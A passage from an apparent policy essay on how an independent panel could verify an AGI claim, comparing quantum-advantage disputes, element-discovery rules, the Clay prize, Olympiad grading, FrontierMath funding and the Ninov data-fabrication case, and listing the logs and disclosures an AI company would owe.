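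When classical methods give inconsistent answers, some of them must be wrong, but that doesn't show that the quantum answer is right, so the quantum claim depends heavily on the built-in checks. Greene (2026) reported in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that IBM dared others to prove it wrong. A few months without a refutation would be weak evidence for the claim, because it took two years for anyone to run Google's 2019 task classically and nearly five to beat the chip's time.

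Even with better checks, researchers still need to ask what a benchmark measures. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, Kalai (2026) warned that agreement with a benchmark doesn't make it the right one. He also worried that classical computing used to calibrate an experiment or select its data could influence the reported results.

### Could rivals test an AGI claim this way?

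Google published its circuits and samples, so challengers didn't need its chip or permission to test the claim. Pan and Zhang downloaded the circuit files. The remaining disputes mostly concern material that Google kept private or never supplied, such as the calibration software and the individual gate errors.

With AI, the equivalent of the circuit files depends on the claim. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model, but people could still check the proof. A claim of general intelligence, however, concerns what a system can do on tasks its developer didn't choose, so outsiders can't test it from a selection of successful outputs. They need to use the system, ideally in the same version and harness that the company used.

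The quantum challengers also had good reasons to test the claim. IBM was a competitor, Kalai had a theory to defend, and specialists in tensor networks could show what their methods could do. AI companies are also rivals with the skill to test one another's claims. But a company that hopes to announce AGI soon may not want to set a demanding standard, so it might attack a competitor's result without challenging a weak test. An AGI panel could therefore pay independent researchers to look for failures, and pay them more for serious ones.

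The hardest condition for an AGI panel to reproduce is a task that anyone can attempt. Sycamore's circuits can be made public because seeing them doesn't make them easier to simulate. Only better methods do, and the contest is meant to find those. Test questions for AI have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them, but then outsiders can't look for shortcuts or faulty questions. A panel could publish each set after using it, along with the system's answers, and write new questions for the next claim.

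Kalai and his colleagues proposed a blind test that might suit AI even better. Independent scientists would write new circuits and send them to Google, which would have to return its samples before anyone could calculate the probabilities classically. The scientists would then take months to check the samples. Google welcomed the idea. For an unreleased AI model, outsiders could write new tasks and set a deadline too short for the company's staff to do the work themselves. The company wouldn't have to release the model, and the tasks would stay secret until the test began. An independent observer would still need to watch the run, since a deadline doesn't rule out an undisclosed harness or a few human corrections.

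Spoofing suggests that a panel could also use challengers before any company makes a claim. The panel could offer a prize to anyone who passes its test with a system that everyone agrees is narrow, and it should fix the test if someone wins. A benchmark may track general ability well among systems that nobody designed to pass it, but stop doing so once a valuable contract depends on the score.

An AGI panel would also have to decide what counts as a successful challenge. A classical computer that produced equally good samples in less time would defeat Google's claim, and both sides understood this from the start. But OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", so even a hundred failures wouldn't refute a claim to have met it. Challengers would need to know which kinds of work count and how large a share of them the system has to fail.

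## Choosing the judges

Anyone with enough graphics processors could challenge Google's quantum claim, but someone has to choose the members of a panel that gives a verdict, and the people who understand a claim best usually work for the claimant or a competitor. The Clay Mathematics Institute and the scientific unions that rule on new elements both have written rules for choosing judges. The unions exclude people with an obvious stake, whereas the institute relies on picking good people and keeping their discussions private.

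### Six judges from two unions

The unions' current rules date from 2017, and Hofmann and colleagues reprinted them with their draft criteria. When a claim to a new element needs investigating, the presidents of IUPAC and IUPAP appoint a Joint Working Party of six members. Each president nominates three, with advice from the union's specialists in inorganic chemistry or nuclear physics. All six must come from different countries. None may come from an institution that is making or disputing the claim, or from one whose earlier claims are in question. The members elect a chair and a vice-chair, and both presidents must approve the choice.

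Under the rules, members should also come from countries that have no part in the claim or dispute, but only "preferably and if possible". Selection was stricter for the Transfermium Working Group, which wrote the 1991 criteria and had no members from countries with a major laboratory in the field. IUPAC's *Criteria that must be satisfied* lists two members each from Britain and France and one each from Canada, Czechoslovakia, Japan, the Netherlands and Poland. Japan counted as neutral then, but a Japanese team has since won credit for element 113. A ban on every competing country would now exclude at least the United States, Russia, Germany and Japan, and therefore many of the people who understand the experiments.

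The unions had already relaxed the ban by 1999, when they appointed four people to judge the claims to elements 110, 111 and 112. Paul Karol, the chair, worked at an American university, although one of the claims to element 110 came from Berkeley. In *On the discovery of the elements 110–112 (IUPAC Technical Report)*, Karol, Nakahara and colleagues (2001) credited element 110 to Darmstadt. They found Berkeley's evidence insufficient because it consisted of a single sequence of decays, recorded with partly faulty electronics. They also asked Darmstadt for more data on the other two elements. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a judge's employer matters more than their nationality.

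Splitting the nominations equally keeps either discipline from taking over the panel, which is a real worry because chemists traditionally look after the periodic table but physicists now make the new elements. Jarlskog, a former president of the physicists' union, argued in *Validation of new superheavy elements and IUPAC-IUPAP joint working group* (2016) that only physicists are competent to judge the claims.

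Yet the panel that judged elements 113, 115, 117 and 118 between 2012 and 2016 had four physicists and one nuclear chemist, Karol, according to Scientific American's *The Battle behind the Periodic Table's Latest Additions*. The complaint makes more sense as one about who received the panel's work. Karol dealt almost exclusively with the chemists' union, which announced the findings before the physicists' union had seen them. So a balanced panel can still end up working for one side. Under the 2017 rules, the presidents of both unions receive the draft report and must approve it before publication.

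A panel of six judges can also split evenly, and the rules contain no voting procedure. This may not matter much in practice. Robert Barber, who served on the 2012–2016 panel, said its members reached consensus on every decision.

### The cost of excluding interested experts

The people the unions exclude are often those who know the most. Vladimir Utyonkov, a physicist at Dubna, told reporters that the 2012–2016 panel lacked "high-level" experts in making heavy elements and that its drafts contained many errors. The panel had just ruled in his laboratory's favour, so he had no obvious reason to attack it. Karol replied that the members had tried to follow the published criteria.

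Claes Fahlander of Lund University in Sweden had a more specific objection. The case for elements 115 and 117 relied partly on a match between their decay chains, and his group had concluded that the chains were very unlikely to match. The panel heard about the problem in February 2015. Barber said the members were very concerned about this type of evidence but decided there was no alternative. More specialists on the panel might not have changed the outcome, but they would have made it easier to believe that the panel had understood the objection.

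The chemists' union brought in specialists to check the panel's findings, but mostly from the laboratories that had made the discoveries. Scientific American reported that one of those laboratories had suggested the only other scientific reviewer. Another committee checked the wording. The union's executive director, Lynn Soby, thought it was appropriate to ask the laboratories because they were the experts. Utyonkov, one of the reviewers, had assumed that 15 independent experts were assessing the science while he and two colleagues checked facts and figures. "I don't know how we can be considered as independent referees," he said.

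The unions had barred the claimants from the panel and then let them review its report. The 2017 rules improve on this by having two editors, one from each union, supervise two to four referees. But the ban on people from a claimant's institution applies only to panel members, so the editors could still send a report to the claimants for review.

The pool of suitable people also seems small. Karol chaired the panel in its successive versions from 1999 to 2016. Barber had been a member of the unions' first working group, whose membership dates from 1987. The 2017 rules call for "continuity" in appointments, which is sensible when so few people have done the job, but it also keeps the decisions in the same hands.

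### Letting competitors write the criteria

The unions made an exception for the group that revised the criteria in 2017. Its terms of reference stated that the ban on people from claimant laboratories did not apply, because the group would not be judging any claims. Four of its six members came from laboratories that had competed for elements:

- Sigurd Hofmann, the chair, from GSI in Darmstadt
- Hideyuki Sakai, the vice-chair, from RIKEN in Japan
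- Sergey Dmitriev, the director of the Dubna laboratory that makes new elements
- Jacklyn Gates, from Berkeley

The other two were James Roberto, a retired associate director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Fahlander. The group therefore included the head of the laboratory that had claimed elements 115 and 117 and a leading critic of the evidence for them.

The case for this choice is strong. The group had to predict how experiments on elements 119 and 120 would turn out, and few people outside these laboratories could have done that well. The members also had reason to check one another, because a criterion that favoured Dubna would have hurt Darmstadt and RIKEN. And a laboratory finds it harder to reject a test that its own director helped to write.

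But competitors also share interests. All four laboratories could gain from a standard that is easy to meet with the separators and detectors they already own, and nobody in the group had a reason to speak for a newcomer with a different method. Some of these laboratories will probably be the first to claim discoveries under the new criteria. GSI's *TASCA 26* (2026), the programme of a conference held in May, lists a talk on RIKEN's search for element 119 and another by Gates on the discovery of new elements. JINR, the institute at Dubna, has reported on calculations for producing elements 119 and 120.

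An alternative was to visit the competitors, as the first working group had done to get the expertise it needed. Greenwood estimated that this work took thousands of hours over five years, including seven week-long meetings. The 2017 group finished its report in about a year.

On balance, the exception seems justified, mainly because different people will apply the criteria. Someone who writes a slightly generous rule in 2018 can't be sure which laboratory it will help, and won't be on the panel if it helps their own. The five months of public comment also gave outsiders a chance to object.

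### The Clay Institute's private committee

The Clay Mathematics Institute selects its judges at its "sole discretion." Once it finds that mathematicians generally accept a proof and that the proof merits detailed consideration, it convenes a special advisory committee. The committee must have at least three members, including at least two experts in the area of the problem. The institute doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

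The committee's deliberations are confidential. For fifty years, no one may publish records of them without permission from both the institute's board of directors and its scientific advisory board. People who write a proof have no right to an explanation either.

The conflict-of-interest rules cover the winners but not the committee. Serving members of the two boards can't receive a prize, and neither can "disqualified persons", a category in US tax law that includes a foundation's large donors, its managers and their close relatives. But a committee member could be the author's former collaborator, or could have spent ten years trying to solve the problem first. The institute's web page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* describes the rules document as a complete statement of the rules and procedures.

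The institute has completed this process once, under an earlier version of the rules, when it awarded Grigoriy Perelman the prize in 2010 for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. A special committee of Simon Donaldson, David Gabai, Mikhail Gromov, Terence Tao and Andrew Wiles sent its recommendation to a scientific advisory board of six, which also included Donaldson and Wiles. The recommendation then went to a board of directors made up of three members of the Clay family. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) named everyone involved, so judges can be named even when their deliberations are confidential.

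It would be hard to find five people better able to recognise a great proof, but the process was weaker as a system of checks because a third of the advisory board was reviewing its own recommendation. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Who's Who*, Donaldson and Wiles are still on the advisory board, and all four current directors have the surname Clay.

Secrecy protects the judges. Mathematicians may have to say that a colleague's proof owes too much to someone else, and they can speak more frankly if the colleague will never read the comments. Secrecy also makes the judges harder to lobby or punish, but outsiders can't tell whether a judge had a stake in the decision, or whether that stake made a difference.

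That drawback was minor in Perelman's case because mathematicians had already accepted the proof. It would be more serious for the Navier–Stokes prize because of the dispute over credit between OpenAI and two mathematicians, one of whom works for its competitor Anthropic. An expert on fluid equations might easily have a consulting contract with one of these companies or free access to its models. The rules don't require the institute to ask about such ties, and if it did, the public might not learn the answer until the 2070s or later.

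The institute has shown no sign of changing this. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, followed Alpöge's announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In it, the institute acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal proof checking was far less developed, but said the principles behind them were still valid. The update did not discuss how to handle judges' ties to AI companies.

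### Two ways to grade an Olympiad

AI companies have often appointed their own judges. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual six-problem contest for school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

Google DeepMind (2025) had the Olympiad's official coordinators grade its answers by the same criteria they used for the students. OpenAI chose its own graders. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, wrote that three former Olympiad medallists had marked each answer independently. They agreed on every score, and the grading was reportedly blind.

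TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported an objection from Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a gold medal because it hadn't used the official marking guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but his objection was fair. OpenAI's claimed score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold that year, so its model would have had a silver if a grader had taken off one point for a gap in a proof.

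There is little reason to think that the medallists got the score wrong. They were competent to mark the problems, and OpenAI published the proofs for others to check. However, a company that hires its own graders can respond to a bad result by looking for other graders or saying nothing. Official grading prevents it from switching graders but not necessarily from staying silent, and it is unclear whether the coordinators would have published a poor score for DeepMind.

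The organisers' own objection was about timing. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, only hours after the Olympiad had made the student winners public. In a post that Willison quotes, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the Olympiad's board had asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Harmonic, another AI company, said the board had asked it and other participating companies to wait until 28 July. DeepMind then got permission to publish early and did so on 21 July.

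OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company had spoken to the Olympiad's side before announcing. He also said OpenAI had declined an earlier invitation to a version of the contest that didn't use ordinary language. So it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the date Harmonic mentioned.

The episode shows that an official judge has little power over a claimant that doesn't need its certificate. The coordinators could refuse to certify OpenAI's score, but OpenAI still made headlines two days before DeepMind.

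### Who paid for FrontierMath

The people who write a test are also judges, because they decide what counts as a correct answer and who sees the test beforehand. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The following month, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored just over 25 percent. Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

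OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI didn't disclose this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3, and even then it left out the terms. The terms came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians who had contributed problems didn't know about the connection.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, but it conceded that nothing had prevented it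 from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. He also described the 50 problems as a set unseen by OpenAI that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Epoch AI was still finishing the set, and OpenAI was going to see the questions. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, was more careful. According to The Decoder, he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on those problems.

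None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but a company can benefit from seeing a test even without training a model on it. For example, it can use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Readers of the o3 announcement couldn't take this into account because they didn't know who held the answers.

Afterwards, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also began contacting individual contributors about their concerns. The main change was that people would know about the sponsor. Epoch AI still depended on money from OpenAI, whose models it tested, and OpenAI commissioned a further set of even harder problems.

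### Finding judges for an AGI claim

It is hard to say how many people could judge an AGI claim without gaining or losing from the verdict. They may have a stake through an employer, shares, a research grant or a public position. Suppose that 1,000 people are qualified and that each of these four ties rules out half of them. If the ties were independent, about 60 people would be left. The real number could be higher because the ties overlap, as when a company's employees also own its shares. It could also be much lower under a strict rule, since almost anyone with a pension in an index fund owns a little of Microsoft and Nvidia. A panel would have to decide how large a holding disqualifies a judge.

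The unions can rely on a rule about institutions because only a few laboratories make new elements, and a scientist's stake nearly always comes from working at one of them. In AI, many people outside the laboratories have a financial stake. If OpenAI claimed to have achieved AGI, the unions' rule would exclude its staff and those of any company disputing the claim, but not a professor who owned OpenAI shares or an engineer at Amazon, one of OpenAI's largest investors. An AGI panel would need a rule that covers financial ties as well as employers, and it should probably cover the past few years too.

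Public positions need different treatment, because most people who have thought hard about AGI have said whether they think it is near, and a panel without any of them would be short of expertise. Kalai usefully audited Google's data despite having publicly predicted that the experiment couldn't succeed. A panel could include people with opposing views if they accept the written criterion. It could also ask each candidate to state in advance what evidence would change their mind.

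Paired nominations work best when the nominators aren't claimants. In 1974 the unions gave the Americans and the Soviets three seats each, and the panel never met. Microsoft and OpenAI could each have named half of their panel, since their interests were opposed, but this would have protected only those two companies. For a public claim, a society of computer scientists might name half the members and an association of psychologists or labour economists the other half. AI companies could object to a candidate for stated reasons, but not propose one.

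Disclosure is easy, and the FrontierMath case suggests that people need to know who paid for a test, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers before the result comes out. The same applies to graders and referees. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though. Readers still have to guess how far to discount a judge's opinion, and they may discount it too much.

Recusal, where a judge steps aside from a particular case, helps with narrow ties such as a grant from one small company. It helps little when a judge works at Google, which competes with nearly every likely claimant. Recusals could also shrink a panel of six to three or four. Drawing each panel by lot from the people on a standing list of perhaps 30 who have no tie to the case would keep panels at full size. The lottery would also make it harder for a company to time its claim for a friendly panel.

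Including people from other fields would make the pool of candidates much larger, and some of them may be better qualified than AI researchers. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, which labour economists study, and psychologists have long measured human abilities. But they might miss technical problems, as critics thought the 2012–2016 element panel had. Greenwood's group overcame this by spending years on the subject, but an AGI panel may not have that long, because an AI model can be out of date within months.

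An AGI panel could save time by treating interested experts as witnesses. The claimant's engineers would explain the system, engineers from rival companies would question them in front of the panel, and both groups would leave before the panel deliberated. The Clay Institute's secrecy would be a poor fit because the panel would be ruling before the field had agreed, and people would need published reasons to trust its decision.

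The panel would also need money that doesn't come from the company it is judging. AI companies could pay into a common fund each year, whether or not they planned to make a claim, with no right to withdraw the money after an unwelcome verdict. The panel should own its test questions so that it never needs a claimant's permission to share them.

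## Evidence, raw data and repetition

A Joint Working Party makes no atoms itself, so its six members depend on evidence from laboratories. Hofmann and colleagues set out in 2020 what that evidence should include. Two earlier claims help explain why they ask for so much. In 1999 a team at Berkeley announced element 118, but its raw data contained no trace of the element. RIKEN in Japan later won credit for element 113 with just three atoms.

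### What a laboratory has to hand over

A laboratory must state clearly that it is claiming a discovery. If its paper reports only a "candidate" for a new element, or a possible indication of one, the panel can't treat it as a claim. The paper should normally appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and the public must be able to read it. The authors should name the criteria they rely on, explain how well the experiment met each one and identify the most important.

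Researchers have to present every decay chain separately, not just averages, and give the time, or at least the period, when the detector recorded it. They also have to distinguish three sources of error: the limited precision of the detector's energy measurements, a possible error in its calibration, and the possibility that a handful of decays is unrepresentative by chance. With three atoms, the chance error can easily be larger than the others. It shrinks as laboratories collect more atoms, but the calibration error doesn't, so later researchers need a separate figure for each.

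A detector also records many unrelated decays, known as background, and a few of them may look like a chain by chance. Laboratories usually calculate how likely this is. Hofmann and colleagues want to see the inputs to the calculation, including the rate of background decays in the relevant energy range and part of the detector. They also suggest a test: the team gradually loosens its limits on time, energy and position and counts how many accidental chains appear.

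They consider misread background the main reason for false results in physics experiments. The worst case is an unknown background, because no calculation can allow for it. The team then has to repeat the experiment under better conditions.

The panel has a right to further information and must ask for it when necessary. It may have to examine the raw data, meaning the detectors' signals before anyone has selected or interpreted them. The laboratory may also have to make these data public.

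### When one experiment is enough

The 1991 working group would have preferred to withhold recognition until someone had reproduced the result, ideally in another laboratory and by a different technique. It decided this would be too strict, because finding even one atom can take an immense amount of work. It was willing to waive repetition if the data left no reasonable doubt and repeating the experiment would be an unreasonable burden. Both conditions have to hold, so a laboratory can't excuse doubtful data by pointing out how hard they were to obtain.

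Hofmann and colleagues kept this rule but distinguished familiar methods from unfamiliar ones. When a laboratory uses an established technique, its earlier successes count as a partial repetition, so a panel can waive the requirement more easily. Repetition is mandatory for methods with little or no track record. The group thinks it is particularly necessary when other teams have tried and failed to confirm a result, because a questionable result is hard to disprove conclusively.

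By their account, the rule has worked. Laboratories reproduced the results that panels accepted, before or after the verdict. In the few cases where confirmation failed, the claimants withdrew the result before anyone received credit.

### Berkeley's element 118

To make element 118, the Berkeley team fired krypton nuclei, which have 36 protons, at lead nuclei, which have 82. Earlier experiments had led physicists to expect far too few fusions for this to work. But Robert Smolańczuk, a visiting theorist, predicted a rate perhaps 100,000 times higher, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002). After runs in April and May 1999, the team reported three atoms of the element and 17 of the 18 alpha particles expected from their decay. The team leader, Ken Gregorich, said the decays "unambiguously signalled" the new element,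 according to Physics World's *Element 118 disappears two years after it was discovered* (2001).

Other laboratories tried to repeat the experiment almost immediately. The most detailed account is in the 2002 report of a formal investigation by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). The Berkeley team had fired about 1.6 quintillion krypton nuclei at the target, by a later estimate, and counted four chains, one of which it didn't publish. GSI in Germany fired 2.9 quintillion and RIKEN 2 quintillion, and neither found any chains.

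If the atoms had formed at the same rate everywhere, the chance that all four would turn up in Berkeley's quarter of the total was about 1 in 270. This was suspicious, but the rate might have depended on small differences in beam energy or detectors. The investigators accepted that the failed repetitions alone could not rule out real events.

The decay times in the published paper were also a warning. Radioactive decay is random, so some nuclei should decay almost at once and others only after several times the average delay. In 2000 the physicist K. H. Schmidt published a statistical test for this and applied it to Berkeley's decay times. They were too similar, with less than a 5 percent chance that real decays would produce them. Gregorich later simulated the experiment a million times, and only 0.82 percent of the simulations produced times as tightly clustered as those in the paper. Schmidt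 could run the test because the team had published each decay time, not just the averages.

The raw data settled the case. In 1999 Victor Ninov, the paper's first author, was the only team member who analysed them. By the spring of 2001, others had learned to do so. When Ninov announced another chain that May, his colleagues searched the same file with their own programs and couldn't find it. They then checked the 1999 files and found none of the published chains there either. The laboratory withdrew the claim in July 2001.

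A technical committee under Gerald Lynch, a Berkeley physicist, worked out what had happened. For the 2001 chain, it compared the output of two analyses of the same data, run about two hours apart. The chain appeared in the first but not in the second. The time stamps ruled out a software fault. The program calculated each event's time by adding up all the intervals before it, so a fault that altered the times within the chain would also have shifted every later time, but the later times were identical in both versions. Someone had evidently edited the text and pasted it back into the log. The pasted section also implied that the computer had read 200 megabytes in five seconds, which it was too slow to do.

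For the third chain of 1999, the committee found successive drafts with different numbers. In one draft, a nucleus landed in the detector and decayed at the same instant. In the next, someone had changed one clock reading from 4068 to 3758, which gave the decay a believable delay.

The formal investigation concluded in March 2002 that Ninov had fabricated the data. He denied it and suggested that someone had removed real events from the tapes. The investigators found no sign of tampering, and the chains from the first run were already missing from an analysis log made days after it, in mid-April 1999. Berkeley dismissed Ninov in May 2002. The journal published the retraction that July, after refusing an earlier version because Ninov wouldn't sign it.

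GSI, where Ninov had worked before, had already rechecked its own experiments on elements 110 to 112 and reported the results in December 2001. Two of the 34 chains it re-examined were in the text files used for the analysis but not in the raw data. The remaining evidence was good enough that GSI didn't have to withdraw any discovery. Sigurd Hofmann, who led this work and later chaired the group that revised the criteria, told Physics Today that it had been "unthinkable" to mistrust a close collaborator and friend.

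The investigators also criticized the rest of the Berkeley team. They found it "incredible" that none of Ninov's 14 co-authors had traced the chains back to the raw data, which would have taken no special expertise. The team's only backups of the tapes were copies on disk, and it hadn't restricted access to the tapes until mid-2001. Two tapes from 2001 were missing, including the one that should have contained the new chain, but the investigators could still examine those data because a disk copy had survived.

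A panel judging the claim to element 118 from the paper alone would have seen much the same evidence as the co-authors did, which was neat chains of decays with an energy and a time for nearly every one. The failed repetitions gave people a reason to look further, but only the raw data could explain the failures.

The element is real. The New York Sun's *Researchers* reported that a team from Dubna and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later made three atoms of it by a different nuclear reaction. The unions credited that team with the discovery.

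### RIKEN's element 113

RIKEN's claim rested on no more atoms than Berkeley's. The team fired zinc, with 30 protons, at bismuth, with 83. *New Result in the Production and Decay of an Isotope* (Morita, Morimoto and colleagues, 2012) lists every period of beam time from September 2003 to August 2012, a total of 553 days. The team produced one atom in 2004, one in 2005 and one in 2012. Between the second and the third, it ran the beam for more than 400 days without finding another.

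Each of the first two atoms emitted four alpha particles in a row, which should have turned it into dubnium (element 105). That nucleus then split in two. Splitting reveals little about which nucleus has split, so the link to known elements was weak. In 2011 the Joint Working Party called the two decay chains promising but did not accept them. It cited the small number of events, the lack of a firm connection to known nuclei and inconsistencies between the chains.

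This was partly bad luck. About two thirds of dubnium-262 nuclei emit an alpha particle instead of splitting, so the chance that the first two would both split was about one in nine. The third atom's dubnium nucleus emitted an alpha particle, and so did the lawrencium nucleus (element 103) that it became. Physicists already knew both nuclei well, so Morita and colleagues could compare their measurements with the established values. Energies are in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

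| Nucleus | Energy measured | Known energies | Half-life measured | Known half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubnium-262 | 8.63 | 8.45 to 8.67 | 39 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Lawrencium-258 | 8.66 | 8.57 to 8.65 | 2.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

The measured half-lives are very uncertain, since the first comes from three decays and the second from one, but both are compatible with the known values. Dubnium is element 105, and the four alpha particles emitted before it formed carried away two protons each, so the original nucleus was element 113.

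Morita and colleagues also showed how they calculated the odds of an accidental chain. The strip of detector where the atom landed recorded an unrelated decay of sufficient energy about once every six minutes. To count as part of the chain, a decay had to occur within a hundredth of the strip's length, which reduced the rate to about one every eleven hours. The first alpha particle appeared 0.667 milliseconds after the atom landed, and the chance of an unrelated decay in that time is about 1 in 60 million. The last appeared after 135 seconds, for which the chance is about 1 in 300. Multiplying the figures for all six decays gives 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸. This is the probability for a single landing, but it would still be negligible for a billion landings.

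The same method showed much weaker evidence for a later step. The chain should have continued to fermium-254, which decays over several hours. The team found two possible signals, one with a 43 percent chance of being accidental and the other with a 70 percent chance, and suggested only that one of them might be real. Publishing these signals with their odds made the team's stronger evidence easier to trust.

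A probability of 10⁻²⁸ rules out coincidence, but a fabricated chain, or a real one that began with a different element, could have an equally low probability.

The inconsistencies between the chains also remained. *Some Aspects on Identification, Decay Properties and Nuclear Structure of the Heaviest Nuclei* (2021) lists the differences. The energy of the first alpha particle varied by up to 0.30 MeV, several times the precision of the detector. Morita and colleagues replied that a nucleus with odd numbers of both protons and neutrons can decay to many different energy levels. Hofmann and colleagues agree that the energies of such decays can spread over about 1 MeV. The explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any set of energies, so the early decays do little to identify the element and the case depends mainly on the end of the chain.

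Other experiments strengthened the evidence for that end of the chain. RIKEN made bohrium-266, the fourth nucleus in the chain, directly from lighter nuclei in 2009, and a Chinese team had already made it using a different reaction. The Joint Working Party gave these experiments considerable weight because they independently established the atomic number of a nucleus in the chain.

The rival claim from Dubna shows that more repetition would not necessarily have helped. Dubna's collaboration had reported element 113 first, in 2004. It later recorded 24 more chains of the same kind, and a team at GSI recorded 22. Dubna would have won easily on the number of atoms, but its chains ended before reaching a known nucleus, and no other reaction established their atomic numbers. Repeating the experiment confirmed that the chains were real but did not show which element they had started from.

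Three atoms were enough to support RIKEN's claim because one of them decayed into known nuclei, other experiments had confirmed part of the decay chain, and the technique had already produced elements 107 to 112. Asking another laboratory for several hundred more days of beam time would have been a heavy burden and removed little doubt.

### What an AI company would owe

AI companies currently provide much less. Marie complained in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (September 2026) that developers publish scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling behind them. An AGI panel could adapt most of the chemists' requirements.

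| A laboratory owes | An AI company would owe |
|---|---|
| An explicit claim of discovery | An explicit claim that a named system meets the panel's definition of AGI |
| The criteria it relies on | The tests it considers decisive, chosen before it runs them |
| Details of the separator and detectors | The exact model version, its settings and the complete harness |
| Every decay chain, with a time stamp | Complete logs of every question, answer and use of a tool, with time stamps |
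| All beam time, including periods with no events | The number of attempts at each question and all discarded runs |
| The background rate behind any probability | Any exposure of the company or the model to the test questions |
| Raw data on request | The original logs and access to the model |

The harness can matter as much as the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives an example in which a different harness raised a score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent.

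The number of attempts can change a result just as much. A system that solves a certain kind of problem once in ten tries will solve about 65 percent of those problems if it gets ten tries at each and needs only one success. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that applies the opposite standard to easy questions, requiring a correct answer every time. Even a system that is right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row. A panel could reasonably use either standard, but it can't interpret a score without knowing which one the company used.

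Discarded runs create a similar problem. RIKEN listed 17 periods of beam time, 14 of which produced nothing, so readers could see how rare the successes were. A system with an even chance on each of 100 questions will average 50 percent. If its developer runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best result, the published score will typically be about 59 percent.

Exposure to test questions during training is the closest AI equivalent of background. A correct answer looks the same whether the system worked it out or remembered it. The developer may not know which happened, because a very large training set is hard to check in full. Hofmann and colleagues' remedy for an unknown background is to repeat the experiment under better conditions. This also works for AI tests, which can be repeated with new questions.

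A panel should also make it difficult to edit the logs without being noticed. As soon as a run ended, the company could send the panel a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone changes the file afterwards. A fingerprint wouldn't expose a log that was false from the beginning, so someone other than the person who ran the test should also recalculate the score from the original records. Berkeley's deputy director, Pier Oddone, drew a similar lesson from the Ninov case, telling Physics Today that independent checking within a group is the first line of defence. He was thinking more of honest mistakes than of fraud.

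Companies will object that complete logs reveal trade secrets. This is a fair reason to let the panel read the logs in confidence, but not to withhold them.

### The rerun of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath. Epoch AI, an outside organization, reran the test on the released version of the model and published its result on 18 April 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, the model scored about 10 percent.

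The gap doesn't show that OpenAI invented its figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the company's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. When OpenAI's Mark Chen presented the higher one, he mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model had used a great deal of computing power on each problem. OpenAI was therefore claiming, roughly, that o3 could score from 10 to 25 percent depending on how much computing power it used, but the headlines gave only the upper figure.

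It is unclear how much each difference contributed. OpenAI had tested the prerelease December model, apparently with more computing power than the public model used. Epoch AI used an updated set of problems and probably a different setup. Outsiders could have separated these effects by running the December model on the new problems or the public model with more computing power, but they didn't have the December model. Similarly, GSI and RIKEN knew in 1999 that their results disagreed with Berkeley's but couldn't tell why without its raw data.

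Such a large gap seems to be unusual. Epoch AI also compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most scores agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so the harness and extra computing probably matter less than they do for research-level mathematics or long tasks, which an AGI claim would depend on heavily.

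### When an AI result can be repeated

A machine-checked proof is the easiest AI result to repeat. Finding the Navier–Stokes proof was expensive, but anyone with the Lean file can have a computer recheck every step for a tiny fraction of the cost. They don't need the model, the harness or the company's cooperation. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed or what the model had read beforehand. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the official problem.

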